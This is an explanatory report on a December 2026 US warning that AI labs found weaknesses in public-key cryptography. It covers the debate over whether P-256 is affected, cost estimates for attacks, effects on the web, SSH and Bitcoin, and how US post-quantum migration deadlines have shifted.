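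Most of the web is at this intermediate stage. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues measured a million public web addresses from 11 places around the world between July 2025 and March 2026. They found that one hybrid approach dominated key exchange, while authentication lagged.

The firm can still automate certificate renewal now, so that a later change doesn't depend on somebody remembering to make it. Google's *Advancing Our Amazing Bet on Asymmetric Cryptography* explains that the difficulty of changing certificates significantly delayed earlier transitions, which is why Chrome's strategy paired better key exchange with more flexible certificates. The firm can also check its chain for P-256 CAs and replace its own server's P-256 key.

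A company that publishes software should give its signing key higher priority than its website's key. Like an intermediate certificate, one signing key protects every customer, and a forger who has it can send them all a false update. Signatures can come second but shouldn't be left until 2030, because a classical attack could make forgery practical sooner.

### Equipment that nobody can update

The accounting firm may have to keep its remote-access device until it can afford another one. Such equipment comes last because it takes the most time and money to replace. But the firm should immediately stop buying devices whose cryptography can't be changed, because it would eventually have to replace those too.

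Some changes are also outside any one organization's control. Hurst found that 16 of the 19 roots behind US caller-ID signatures use P-256, and so do 21 of the 24 unexpired roots behind mobile driving licences. The organization that manages the internet's central address directory plans to create the directory's first P-256 key on 30 April 2027, about six weeks after Chrome's deadline. It made this plan before the December warning.

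### The costs of hurrying

A hurried change can disrupt the systems it is meant to protect. An ML-KEM-768 public key takes 1,184 bytes, so a browser that offers the hybrid often can't fit its opening message into one network packet. When Chrome turned on an early version by default in 2024, some servers and firewalls couldn't handle the longer message and the connections failed. Replacing certificates carries a similar risk, because an old payment terminal may not recognize a new root certificate, or an administrator may forget to update one of the servers.

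In *Don't Panic!*, Lefkowitz (2026) argues that the recent advances should matter little or not at all to the general public, and relatively little even to most IT professionals. Lefkowitz has experience in information security but acknowledges not being a cryptographer. Persichetti, a cryptography researcher quoted by Paoletto, similarly says that individuals don't have to do anything because they don't design the systems. They can let their phones and browsers update as usual.

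Geller reported that the experts who urged calm still wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. For a toy shop in December, a few weeks' delay is probably the better choice. A failed change could lose it sales on the busiest days of the year, while waiting until mid-January to turn on the hybrid would let an attacker record only a few more weeks of orders. A law firm handling a case that interests a foreign government has more to lose if its data is recorded during those weeks, so it should test the change now and make it as soon as it works.

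The toy shop should still set a date. Hurst recalls that the White House budget office told federal agencies to sign their internet address records by December 2009, after they received guidance and a pilot to practise on. Nearly seventeen years later, NIST can still find federal domains without signatures.

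## What weaknesses did the AI companies find?

Google and Mozilla began dropping P-256 the day after the warning, although no official had named that curve. Two days later Anthropic and OpenAI described their findings in a little more detail, but they did not name an algorithm either. Few facts are confirmed, and the case against P-256 is an inference, mostly from what the NSA included in its advisory and what it left out.

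### What the companies and a British official have confirmed

In the statement Anthropic posted on 5 December, the two companies say their researchers "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" in recent months, while testing unreleased models. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and say its 2 December announcement referred to these discoveries.

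The agencies say the weaknesses are "in the underlying mathematics" and have always existed. This rules out a programming mistake like Heartbleed, a 2014 bug that let attackers read the memory of many web servers. A patch removes that kind of mistake from the one product it affects, but a mathematical weakness affects every correct implementation of a method, so the remedy is a longer key or a different method.

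The companies also say the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. This makes it unlikely that the weakness is in a symmetric cipher such as AES, although the companies don't say so. A browser that switches to ML-KEM still encrypts the page with AES, so the switch wouldn't help if AES were the problem. That leaves the older public-key methods: RSA, elliptic curves, and the original, non-curve forms of Diffie–Hellman and DSA.

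The companies don't say whether they found the same weaknesses, how much easier an attack has become or whether it needs a quantum computer. Johnson takes their statement to suggest that their technology isn't close to completely breaking any form of modern cryptography. That goes further than the statement itself, in which the companies deny only an immediate threat to the public. Johnson also notes that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the discoveries weaken the affected standards or crack them.

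Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), had already confirmed the problem to journalists on 3 December. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". He said it concerned algorithms currently in use and was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice result, but he would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

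Whitehouse didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security". He may have meant that an attack is too expensive for anyone but a government, or only that criminals don't know the method.

His confirmation is only partly independent, because the NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. It is unclear whether British mathematicians checked the work themselves. The American reassurances aren't independent of one another either. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the administration and the two companies coordinated their statements of 5 December. An unnamed US official told the reporters that "bank accounts are not being drained", which is reassuring about the present but doesn't help identify the weakness.

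### Why Valsorda suspects 256-bit curves

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library for the Go programming language, published his interpretation within hours of the NSA advisory. He worked from the public documents and apologized for the hasty draft. He concluded that P-256 and Curve25519 were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", but thought RSA and P-384 might still be acceptable for a while.

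His main clue is the NSA's list of algorithms to look for in an inventory, which includes P-256 and Ed25519 but not RSA.

Valsorda finds another hint in the entry for pairing-based cryptography. These methods mostly use groups with about 2²⁵⁶ elements, so the best general attack takes about as many steps as it does on P-256. The group size of one popular curve, BLS12-381, is a 255-bit number, despite the 381 in the curve's name.

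The NSA's fallback for roots fits the same theory. It allows P-384 and RSA, even RSA-2048 in some old systems, but not P-256. The NSA might well have written this advice if it had just learned of a weakness in 256-bit curves and had no new worry about RSA.

The agencies might have written nearly the same thing even without a new worry about elliptic curves. Hurst points out that the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. P-256, Ed25519, DSA and pairing-based methods were therefore already off the approved lists.

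Some of the entries also fit poorly with a warning about 256-bit curves. DSA and the older Diffie–Hellman groups don't use elliptic curves. EdDSA includes Ed448, which uses a much larger curve than Ed25519. Valsorda writes that Ed25519 is the only form of EdDSA in NIST's specifications, but NIST's 2023 signature standard, FIPS 186-5, includes both. A general list of unapproved methods would naturally include all of these entries.

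Hurst guessed that the urgency comes from AI getting better at mathematics, which will probably turn up surprises, and from the government knowing how long it takes to change its systems. He allowed that Valsorda might be right and said the public wording wasn't enough to tell. He wrote this on 2 December, before Google announced its deadline and before the companies confirmed that they had found specific weaknesses. Their confirmation makes general caution a less complete explanation for the warning, but it doesn't show that the weaknesses are in elliptic curves.

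### The missing RSA-2048

If the NSA was just listing unapproved algorithms, RSA-2048 should have been an obvious example, because it is extremely common and NIST rates it as weaker than P-256. Garrett, who stresses that he isn't a cryptographer, offers two explanations for the NSA's leniency: old systems may need RSA-2048, or P-256 may now be the weaker of the two.

The need to support old systems explains the exception for roots better than it explains why the inventory's examples leave out RSA-2048. An owner who must keep an RSA-2048 key for another three years still needs a record of where it is. The omission therefore supports Valsorda's view, but it isn't strong evidence, because the NSA introduced the list with "e.g." and officials may have left RSA-2048 out for no particular reason.

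Google's plans for Chrome are a better clue, as Garrett notes, because the browser will reject P-256 intermediate certificates but still accept RSA-2048 ones. If Google were just following the NSA's old list, it would have reason to drop both. The choice also inconveniences Google's own certificate authority.

But Google may have kept RSA-2048 because so many websites depend on it. Google hasn't explained the decision, and it is unclear whether anyone told the company what the weaknesses are. Mozilla's cryptographers said they had not been told, so Mozilla's move away from P-256 is weaker evidence than it seems. They may have reached their view from the same public clues as Valsorda, in which case their agreement is not separate evidence.

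Soghoian notes that in its 3 December statement, NIST referred only to "quantum-vulnerable" standards. That term covers both RSA and elliptic curves, so it doesn't help decide between them.

### Would an attack need a quantum computer?

Valsorda believes the companies found a classical attack. In its press release, the NSA lists the discoveries separately from quantum computing and doesn't mention any advance in quantum hardware. Valsorda argues that a new quantum algorithm wouldn't be a significant threat without a machine to run it.

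This is plausible. Published estimates of the quantum computer needed to break a 256-bit curve had already fallen sharply by March, and another large fall might alarm the NSA even if nobody had built a better machine.

The NSA still accepts P-384. If it meant to warn operators off P-256 but leave them on P-384 for now, it was probably thinking of a classical attack, because a quantum computer that could break P-256 would need to be only moderately larger to break P-384. If the list is routine, as Hurst suspects, this argument fails and the only remaining evidence is the wording of the press release.

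### How far is "weakened" from "practical"?

Part of the public alarm came from the word "broken". The cryptographer Schneier (2026) explains in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can use the weakness against a working system.

Cryptographers could fairly call the P-256 curve broken, for example, if someone found an attack that took 65,000 times fewer steps than the best one known. But the curve's security rating would only fall to that of RSA-2048, and an attacker would still need about 5 × 10³³ steps.

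To put this in money, suppose for illustration that a dollar of rented computing buys 100 trillion steps.

| How much cheaper the attack becomes | Steps remaining | Cost to break one P-256 key |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2¹²⁸ | $3 trillion trillion |
| 65,536 times (16 bits) | 2¹¹² | $52 billion billion |
| 4 billion times (32 bits) | 2⁹⁶ | $790 trillion |
| 280 trillion times (48 bits) | 2⁸⁰ | $12 billion |
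| 290 million billion times (58 bits) | 2⁷⁰ | $12 million |
| 18 billion billion times (64 bits) | 2⁶⁴ | $180,000 |

With a loss of 32 bits, breaking one key would still cost several times the world's annual economic output. With a loss of 58 bits, an intelligence service could afford to break a few selected keys, and with a loss of 64, a criminal gang could afford to break one. If computing were a thousand times cheaper than in the example, each of these thresholds would be about ten bits lower.

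Garrett tries to estimate where P-256 now falls on this scale. He takes Chrome's preference for RSA-2048 intermediates as a sign that P-256 is weaker than RSA-2048. But Chrome will still accept P-256 for a website's own key, and it doesn't accept RSA-1024, so he suggests that RSA-1024 may be a lower bound. Cryptographers generally put RSA-1024 at about 80 bits, which would place P-256 between 80 and 112 bits.

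In the table, that range runs from $12 billion per key to more money than exists. Garrett says this leaves a "huge gulf of uncertainty". The lower bound is doubtful because Google might tolerate a weaker key for a single site than for an intermediate, and it is leaving site keys alone only for now.

The size of the present weakness also matters because, as Valsorda warns, attacks only get better. If the attack on P-256 now takes 2¹¹² steps, researchers would have to reduce that by another factor of 4 billion to reach 2⁸⁰. If it already takes 2⁸⁰, an improvement of about a thousand times would lower the cost of breaking a key from $12 billion to $12 million. The NSA could reasonably want people to hurry in the second case, even though nobody would be likely to spend $12 billion on a key today.

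Even a severe attack on P-256 could leave P-384 safe. Without such an attack, breaking P-384 takes 2¹⁹² steps, which gives it 192 bits of security, compared with 128 for P-256. If an attack removed 48 bits from P-256, leaving it with 80, P-384 would still have 144 bits if it lost the same number, or 120 if it lost the same proportion. The NSA's acceptance of P-384 as a temporary choice is therefore compatible with almost any degree of damage to P-256.

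### What Prince, Schneier and Joyce could know

Matthew Prince of Cloudflare has the clearest claim to inside knowledge among the people outside government and the two AI companies who have commented publicly by name. "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal," he wrote in a post quoted in *Cloudflare CEO Issues Urgent Warning Over Internet Encryption* (Robinson, 2026). He said he couldn't yet give all the details and suggested that "post-AI" might be a better name for post-quantum standards, which fits Valsorda's view that the attack doesn't need a quantum computer.

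In an interview the day before the public warning, Prince said that AI was on course to break some of the mathematics that keeps the internet secure (Nolan, 2026, *‘This isn’t over’*).

His advice was broader than Valsorda's. He told people to assume that the discoveries affect any system using RSA or elliptic curves (Torpey, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*). This may mean that the weaknesses extend to RSA, but the advice doesn't establish that. Someone who had promised not to identify the algorithm could name both families without breaking that promise, and the advice would still be sound because a quantum computer would eventually break both. Cloudflare also sells services that include post-quantum protection, so it benefits when customers take the threat seriously.

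Schneier's evidence is more specific but second-hand. The warning surprised him at first because post-quantum algorithms are newer and less studied than the old ones, which could make them more vulnerable to AI. He then read the NSA's inventory list and thought it implied a break in elliptic curves, though almost certainly not one that exposed working systems. He later added to his post that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken.

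He didn't know the details and said that they mattered. He also didn't name his source, so readers can't tell whether the source had seen the findings or had only heard the theory that cryptographers were already discussing. If the source had seen the findings, this is the best public evidence that P-256 is involved. Even then, it wouldn't show whether breaking a key costs $12 million or exceeds the world's economic output.

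Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, understands how the agency writes advisories, but there is no public sign that he has seen the findings. His view that people are reading too much into the documents is a reason to be more cautious about Valsorda's method, which depends on small choices of wording. It doesn't contradict Valsorda's conclusion, because a weakness in P-256 that would take years to become practical would fit well with Joyce calling the matter a strategic priority.

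### What it would mean for the web, SSH and Bitcoin

Much of the practical advice is the same under every interpretation, because all of them eventually lead to post-quantum methods. The advice differs in which older methods people can use in the meantime.

| | No practical attack soon, as Joyce's view suggests | 256-bit curves at risk, as Valsorda infers | RSA at risk too, as Prince advises people to assume |
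|---|---|---|---|
| Web traffic | Use hybrid key exchange for long-lived secrets; change certificates on schedule | Use hybrids everywhere; replace P-256 certificates with P-384 or RSA | Use hybrids everywhere; no older kind of certificate is a dependable replacement |
| SSH keys | Replace Ed25519 keys at a planned upgrade | Replace Ed25519 keys soon; RSA-3072 will do for now | Move to keys that include ML-DSA |
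| Bitcoin | Prepare for a quantum computer | Coins whose public keys are visible are at risk first | No further change, because Bitcoin signatures don't use RSA |

**Web traffic.** An attacker who could break Curve25519 or P-256 could read recorded sessions that relied on that curve alone. Whitehouse told journalists that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. The other 30%, and most traffic recorded before hybrids became common, would not have that protection.

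Modern connections normally use fresh secrets each time, so breaking one exchange reveals only one session. Each break costs $12 million, so an intelligence service might decrypt a diplomat's messages but not the online purchases of a whole town. A weakness in RSA could expose more of the traffic in old archives, because breaking one server's long-term key could reveal years of sessions that used the older RSA method of key establishment.

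Protecting website identity would be harder if RSA were also weak. A bank can replace a P-256 certificate with an RSA or P-384 one today, but if it could trust none of these, it would have to wait for post-quantum certificates.

Administrators use SSH keys to log in to servers remotely. An administrator keeps a private key on a laptop and puts the matching public key on each server. At login, the laptop signs a message and the server checks the signature. Many people use Ed25519 for these signatures.

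The public key isn't secret. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, publishes its users' SSH public keys where anyone can look them up. An attacker who could compute the private key from one of these could log in to any reachable server that still accepted it, without recording any traffic or stealing the laptop.

Garrett isn't sure that Ed25519 is affected. Its curve has a different equation from P-256, and a weakness specific to the NIST curves might not apply to it. If the problem affects elliptic curves in general, he thinks it is reasonable to suspect that Ed25519 has weakened to the same degree, and that moving away from it is a good plan.

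Valsorda recommends updating OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, to version 10.6 and creating a new kind of key that combines Ed25519 with ML-DSA. As with an old root certificate, the administrator must then delete the old public key from every server. This is tedious but much easier than replacing a root certificate in millions of devices, because the same organization usually controls both the laptops and the servers.

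Prince's advice had its most visible effect on the price of Bitcoin. Torpey reports that Bitcoin was trading at about $59,300 soon after Prince posted and bottomed out at roughly $50,900 the next morning, about 14% lower. The drop shows how worried traders were, but most of them knew no more about the weaknesses than anyone else.

They had reason to worry. Bitcoin uses the 256-bit curve secp256k1, and anyone with a coin's private key can sign a transaction that spends the coin. The NSA doesn't name secp256k1, but its entry for curves other than P-384 or P-521 includes it. Garrett thinks that if Ed25519 is weak, secp256k1 probably is too, though his argument again assumes that the weakness isn't specific to P-256 and related curves.

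The danger would vary from coin to coin. Many Bitcoin addresses contain only a hash of the public key, so an attacker has no public key to work from until the owner reveals it when spending. The attacker would then have to find the private key before the network confirmed the payment, which often takes about ten minutes, so an attack that needed weeks of computing would be too slow.

Anyone can see the public keys for coins in some early addresses and for coins left at an address the owner has already spent from. A thief could take as long as necessary to break those keys. At the prices in the table, spending $12 million to break a key that controlled $1 million would make no sense, but a key that controlled $500 million would be an attractive target. A large theft would be visible on Bitcoin's public ledger, so a government that wanted to keep its ability to break keys secret might leave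 the coins alone.

Owners can reduce the risk by moving coins to a new address that hides the public key and not reusing that address after spending from it. A lasting fix is harder because no browser maker or certificate authority can retire secp256k1 for Bitcoin. Its users would have to agree on a new signature method, install software that supports it and move their coins. People who have lost their private keys can't move their coins, so those would stay on the old curve.

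## How does the warning differ from earlier US timelines?

The US government had been preparing for eleven years to replace RSA and elliptic curves when the joint statement came out. Until December 2026, its main stated reason was that somebody might build a quantum computer large enough to break them. The deadlines had moved closer, most sharply in June 2026. In December the agencies added a second reason and asked for a faster transition, but didn't set a new date.

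### From an announcement to a goal

In August 2015 the NSA announced plans to move National Security Systems to quantum-resistant algorithms. It had no such algorithms to recommend yet, and it set no deadline.

President Biden set the first government-wide target on 4 May 2022, when he signed National Security Memorandum 10. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Promoting United States Leadership in Quantum Computing* (2022) makes 2035 the target date for removing as much quantum risk "as is feasible". Under that wording, an agency could keep some vulnerable systems after 2035 and argue that replacing them wasn't feasible. Biden called the migration an imperative for the whole economy, but he gave orders only to federal agencies.

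At that point the administration also worried that agencies would move too early. Until NIST finished its standards, civilian agencies could test quantum-resistant products but not buy them for their working systems. The caution proved wise that summer, when researchers broke SIKE, one of the candidate algorithms.

Biden also set deadlines for several later documents. NIST had 90 days after publishing the first new standards to propose a timetable for retiring the old algorithms. The White House budget office had a year from the same date to tell civilian agencies to plan their upgrades.

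In September 2022 the NSA published CNSA 2.0 with its first timetable. It wanted firmware signing and network equipment such as routers to use only the new algorithms by 2030, and browsers, servers and operating systems to do so by 2033.

The factsheet that the NSA, CISA and NIST published in August 2023 set no deadline of its own and referred readers to Biden's memorandum. The agencies told organizations to draw up a roadmap, question their vendors, make an inventory and plan to protect the most sensitive systems first. The NSA quoted Rob Joyce, then its director of cybersecurity, urging people to begin that day and "not wait until the last minute". His call for calm in December 2026 is consistent with this, since both times he treated the migration as important long-term work.

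### Deprecated, then disallowed

NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024. That November it published a draft plan for retiring older algorithms, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024). Under the plan, NIST would first deprecate an algorithm, meaning people could still use it at their own risk, and then disallow it, meaning federal systems would have to stop using it.

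NAESB, a standards body for the North American energy industry, reproduces the draft's table for signatures. NIST would deprecate methods with 112 bits of security, such as RSA-2048, after 2030. Stronger methods, such as P-256 and RSA-3072, would stay fully acceptable through 2035, after which NIST would disallow both groups.

The division by strength did little to protect against quantum computers, because longer keys barely help against them. It makes more sense as a precaution against faster ordinary computers and gradually improving attacks.

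When Moody (2024) announced the draft of *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* on a public mailing list, Mike Gardiner asked why NIST would treat an algorithm as acceptable until just before forbidding it. He suggested deprecating everything in 2030 or 2033.

Two executive orders in 2025 made smaller changes. In January, President Biden told agencies to start asking for post-quantum support when they bought certain products. In June, President Trump dropped that rule with Executive Order 14306 but kept a requirement that agencies support TLS 1.3 by 2 January 2030. Servers need TLS 1.3 to use ML-KEM.

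In March 2026, NIST was still presenting 2030 and 2035 as proposed dates, in slides by Regenscheid (2026), who co-wrote the draft.

### The June 2026 deadlines

Trump signed Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), on 22 June 2026. It requires federal agencies' most important systems to use post-quantum key establishment by 31 December 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031. The White House posted a copy of the same order with the number 14409.

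The deadlines cover "high value assets", which are information and systems that an agency has formally designated as especially important, and "high impact systems", where a failure of secrecy, accuracy or availability would do severe damage. They don't apply to National Security Systems, because those have their own rules.

Despite its broad title, the order justifies the migration only by the danger from large quantum computers and from adversaries who record data now so they can decrypt it with those computers later.

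The order will also affect some private companies. It gives the council that writes federal purchasing rules 180 days to propose a rule requiring covered contractors to meet NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, told Cybersecurity Dive that the order set "appropriately aggressive timelines" for agencies.

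The budget office issued memorandum M-26-15 two days later, about ten months after the date Biden had set for such instructions. In it, Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, adopts Biden's phrase about reducing as much quantum risk as feasible but changes the date from 2035 to 31 December 2030. Vought, who directs the office, divides the work into five phases:

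- **2026–2027:** find the vulnerable cryptography and plan.
- **2027–2028:** run pilots and move some priority systems early.
- **2028–2030:** move key establishment on the most important systems.
- **2031:** move signatures on the same systems.
- **By 2035:** finish the rest, depending on risk and on what companies sell.

So the 2035 date still applied to less important systems. Even for the important ones, most of the replacement would happen in the third phase, after about two years of preparation.

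The 180-day limit for the contractor proposal ends on 19 December 2026. Three other tasks in the order have the same limit: a NIST pilot migration, a faster process for validating cryptographic products and an NSA report on the progress of National Security Systems. If new documents on these subjects appear in the weeks after the joint statement, the AI discoveries won't necessarily be the reason.

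### The dates the agencies had in October

On 1 October the NSA restated the 2027 and 2030 dates for National Security Systems. The title of its announcement mentioned only "Quantum Computing Threats", and the NSA did not suggest in the text that AI might find new attacks.

NIST (2026) published its final retirement plan on 27 October, keeping the two dates but answering Gardiner's objection. RSA and elliptic curves will now be deprecated after 2030 at every approved key size, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026). P-256 and RSA-3072 had therefore lost five years of full approval before the December warning.

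Federal agencies had to submit their migration plans by 22 October, five days earlier. Vought had told them to follow NIST's report, but they had to write the plans when only the draft was available.

NIST already considered the schedule tight. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) quotes the final report as saying the federal deadlines "leave little margin" and will require "immediate and sustained action".

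The agencies were also poorly prepared. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examined 24 agencies and found that none had fully carried out the three preparatory practices it reviewed. Their problems included incomplete inventories, missing test plans and too few people who understood cryptography. NIST estimated that replacing the old algorithms in all deployed technology could take 10 to 20 years.

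The table includes the December documents for comparison.

| Date | Document | Reason | Deadline | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | NSA announcement | Quantum computers | None | National Security Systems |
| May 2022 | National Security Memorandum 10 | Quantum computers | As much risk as feasible removed by 2035 | Federal agencies; encouragement for others |
| September 2022 | First CNSA 2.0 timetable | Quantum computers | 2030 or 2033 for most equipment | National Security Systems |
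| August 2023 | NSA, CISA and NIST factsheet | Quantum computers | None of its own | Government, defense suppliers and others |
| November 2024 | NIST draft plan | Quantum computers | 112-bit methods deprecated after 2030; all disallowed after 2035 | Users of NIST standards |
| June 2025 | Executive Order 14306 | Quantum computers | TLS 1.3 by 2 January 2030 | Federal agencies |
| 22 June 2026 | Executive Order 14412 | Quantum computers | Key establishment by end of 2030; signatures by end of 2031 | Most important civilian systems |
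| 24 June 2026 | M-26-15 | Quantum computers | The same, with the rest by 2035 | Civilian systems |
| 1 October 2026 | NSA measures | Quantum computers | New systems from 2027; incapable old ones out by 2030 | National Security Systems |
| 27 October 2026 | NIST final plan | Quantum computers | All sizes deprecated after 2030 and disallowed after 2035 | Users of NIST standards |
| 2 December 2026 | Joint statement | AI discoveries | None | Government and industry |
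| 2 December 2026 | NSA press release | AI discoveries and quantum computers | No new date; "immediately accelerate" | National Security Systems |
| 3 December 2026 | NIST statement | AI and quantum computers | New retirement timetable "soon" | Public and private organizations |

### What the agencies changed in December

The clearest change is the stated cause. Earlier documents treated the mathematics as mostly settled, since Shor's algorithm already existed and engineers still had to build a quantum computer that could run it. In December, the government said that AI was advancing the mathematics too.

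The joint statement, as posted by the NSA, sets no new deadline and leaves the dates in Executive Order 14412 unchanged. The NSA also sets no new deadline in its own press release, but tells owners of sensitive systems to "immediately accelerate". The requirement that starts in January was already in force as policy.

The word "immediately" is therefore a smaller change than it looks, because NIST had asked for immediate action in October and Joyce had told organizations in 2023 not to wait. An agency can begin immediately and still follow a schedule that ends in 2030, but an instruction to accelerate means that the schedule itself is too slow. An agency that planned to spend all of 2027 on its inventory, as M-26-15 allows, now has reason to run a pilot at the same time.

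NIST (2026) went further in a short statement the next day, 3 December. Citing advances in both AI and quantum computing, it told organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned transition, starting with critical and high-risk systems. It also said it was "prudent and urgent" for NIST and other cryptographers to review their projections of how long the vulnerable methods would remain adequate.

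Soghoian reports that NIST is assessing its current standards and has promised to release a more aggressive retirement timetable soon. NIST took almost two years to turn its draft into a final plan, then reopened that plan after 37 days, a step that a routine reminder wouldn't have required.

NIST hasn't said which dates will change. It could move up the deadline for deprecation (the end of 2030), the deadline for a ban (the end of 2035), or both. It could also set different dates for different algorithms again and retire P-256 before P-384, which would make sense if the undisclosed findings mainly weaken smaller curves. Civilian agencies generally have to follow NIST's cryptographic standards, so an earlier ban could shorten their schedule even if Trump doesn't change the deadlines in his order.

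### When is data exposed?

Mosca's inequality, named after the mathematician Michele Mosca, shows why people should act years before an attack exists. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years that the upgrade will take, and z the number of years until an attacker can break the old method. Some data is exposed if

x + y > z.

Suppose an agency's messages must stay secret for 10 years and its upgrade to new encryption will take 4. The last message it sends under the old encryption, in year 4, must stay secret until year 14. If the old encryption is broken in year 12, anyone who recorded that message can read it two years too early. A break in year 15 would come after the message no longer needs to be secret.

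This table shows what happens for other dates, assuming that somebody recorded all the agency's traffic.

| Year of the break | Messages an attacker can read too early | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | None | None |
| 12 | Those from the last two years of the upgrade | 2 years |
| 10 | All those sent during the upgrade | 4 years |
| 5 | The same, and those from the five years before it | 9 years |
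| 2 | The same, and those from the eight years before it | 10 years |

In the last row, the agency keeps using the old method for two years after the break, so an attacker can read its new messages as they arrive.

A faster upgrade can't always solve the problem. If the encryption is broken eight years from now, some secrets that must be kept for ten years will be exposed even if the agency upgrades everything today, because it sent them in the past two years and the attacker already has copies. Upgrading only stops the attacker from collecting more messages to decrypt later.

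The example is close to the government's own position. The deadline for key establishment is just over four years after the joint statement. If information sent under the old method in late 2030 must stay secret for ten years, it needs protection until late 2040. But Vought wrote in June that a quantum computer able to break these methods might arrive in the coming decade. If one arrived in 2036, it would expose that information four years early.

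To protect every secret that must be kept for ten years against a machine in 2036, agencies would have had to finish in 2026. The June deadlines were a compromise between the danger and the speed at which agencies could work, and under the more pessimistic hardware forecasts they were always too late to protect all such secrets. Officials therefore asked for the most sensitive data to go first. The risk of finishing too late would have been a good reason to hurry even without the AI discoveries.

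For most signatures x is close to zero, because a forgery is useless once nobody accepts the old method. Signatures are therefore at risk if y is greater than z. An organization that needs four years to replace its signatures is safe if the break comes in year 5, whereas the data in the earlier example would lose nine years of secrecy. This helps to explain why the order gives agencies an extra year for signatures. A router whose firmware check cannot be changed is an exception, because its y may be the 20 years until somebody throws it away.

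### Why the date of a classical attack is harder to guess

Forecasters can track progress in quantum computing by counting qubits. Suppose the best machine has 1,000 physical qubits and an attack needs a million. The number must double about ten times, which would take ten years if it doubles every year and twenty if it doubles every two years. Qubit counts leave out a lot, including error rates, but forecasters can track error rates too.

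These forecasts have never been very reliable, partly because mathematicians keep reducing the number of qubits that an attack needs. The estimate for RSA-2048 fell from about 20 million qubits to under one million, which eliminated the need for more than four doublings in the number of qubits without any new hardware. Coker reported that by October, companies including Microsoft were warning that a capable machine might appear within five years. Still, building one takes time, money and a large team, so outsiders have some chance of seeing it coming.

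A classical attack would run on computers that already exist. It needs only a new idea, and nobody can measure how close researchers are to finding one. Researchers had examined SIKE for years before an attack that ran on ordinary computers suddenly ended its use. The Exponential Time Hypothesis looked as secure in September 2026 as it had for decades, and in October AI systems refuted it. There was very little warning in the public record in either case, though neither shows that RSA or P-256 will be broken the same way.

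If such an event has a fixed chance p of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once within n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The chances in the first column below are invented, because no public evidence supports a particular figure. Four years is the length of the upgrade in the example, and 14 years is the time until its last message no longer needs protection.

| Chance of a practical attack each year | Within 4 years | Within 14 years |
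|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 13% |
| 5% | 19% | 51% |
| 20% | 59% | 96% |

In this table, the attack is as likely to come next year as in ten years' time. Planners therefore have no safe period at the start in which to prepare, whereas those who trusted a hardware forecast could treat the next few years as fairly safe.

Finishing sooner also reduces the risk to signatures more than the risk to secrets. At a 5% annual risk, finishing in two years rather than four cuts the risk to signatures from 19% to 10%. It cuts the risk to the last vulnerable message that must stay secret for ten years only from 51% to 46%, because most of that risk comes from the ten years after the message is sent. Hurrying is still worthwhile for secrets because the agency would send fewer vulnerable messages. But a possible classical attack especially strengthens the case for quickly upgrading signatures, which the order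 had scheduled last.

Anyone who has seen the undisclosed findings should be able to estimate z more accurately. They still have to guess how quickly researchers and models will improve the attack, and everyone else must also guess the resources it now requires. The review that NIST asked for on 3 December is in effect a new attempt to estimate z.

The inequality also uses a single date for a break, but an intelligence service may be able to afford an attack years before a criminal can use it. So z may already be very small for an embassy but still large for a bank's customers.

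### Is this a new policy?

The December statement arguably changed very little. The government still wants people to adopt ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which NIST standardized in 2024. The deadlines for important federal systems had already moved from 2035 to 2030 and 2031, and NIST had already decided to deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at every key size. Other governments were setting dates between 2028 and 2030, and several large technology companies were aiming for 2029.

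Officials had also allowed for unexpected mathematical advances. Biden's 2022 definition of quantum-resistant cryptography required it to withstand ordinary computers as well as quantum ones. In M-26-15, Vought told agencies to make their algorithms easy to replace so they could respond to "any future cryptographic vulnerability". Biden had already made this agility central to the migration four years before Otto reported in December that it had become the real measure of readiness.

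Hurst, who has managed such migrations, reads the NSA's message to mean that people who already know what to do should act while they can still choose their own schedule. This is a fair description for an agency that was on time in October, because its next task is still the same inventory or pilot and its final systems will use the same algorithms.

The warning differs more from earlier timelines for anyone who planned to rely on an older method in the meantime. Under NIST's October plan, an organization could use P-256 with full approval until the end of 2030 and at its own risk until the end of 2035. Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys in March 2027. Moving from P-256 to P-384 looked like wasted work when quantum computers were the only concern, but it may now give such an organization a few more years.

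The new reason also removes an excuse for delay. A manager who thought useful quantum computers were 30 years away could reasonably have put the work off, at least for data that wouldn't matter by then. To justify waiting now, that manager must also be confident about future advances in mathematics. Two of the companies best placed to judge those advances plan to finish their own upgrades in the first half of 2027.

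On balance, the government changed its estimate of the danger in December more than it changed what it wants people to install. NIST's promise is the best evidence that the warning really differs from earlier timelines, because NIST was willing to reopen dates it had only just made final. The size of the difference will depend on the new dates. A ban in 2034 would be a small correction, while a ban in 2029 would come before the deadlines in Trump's order and would force many agencies to rewrite the plans they submitted in October.

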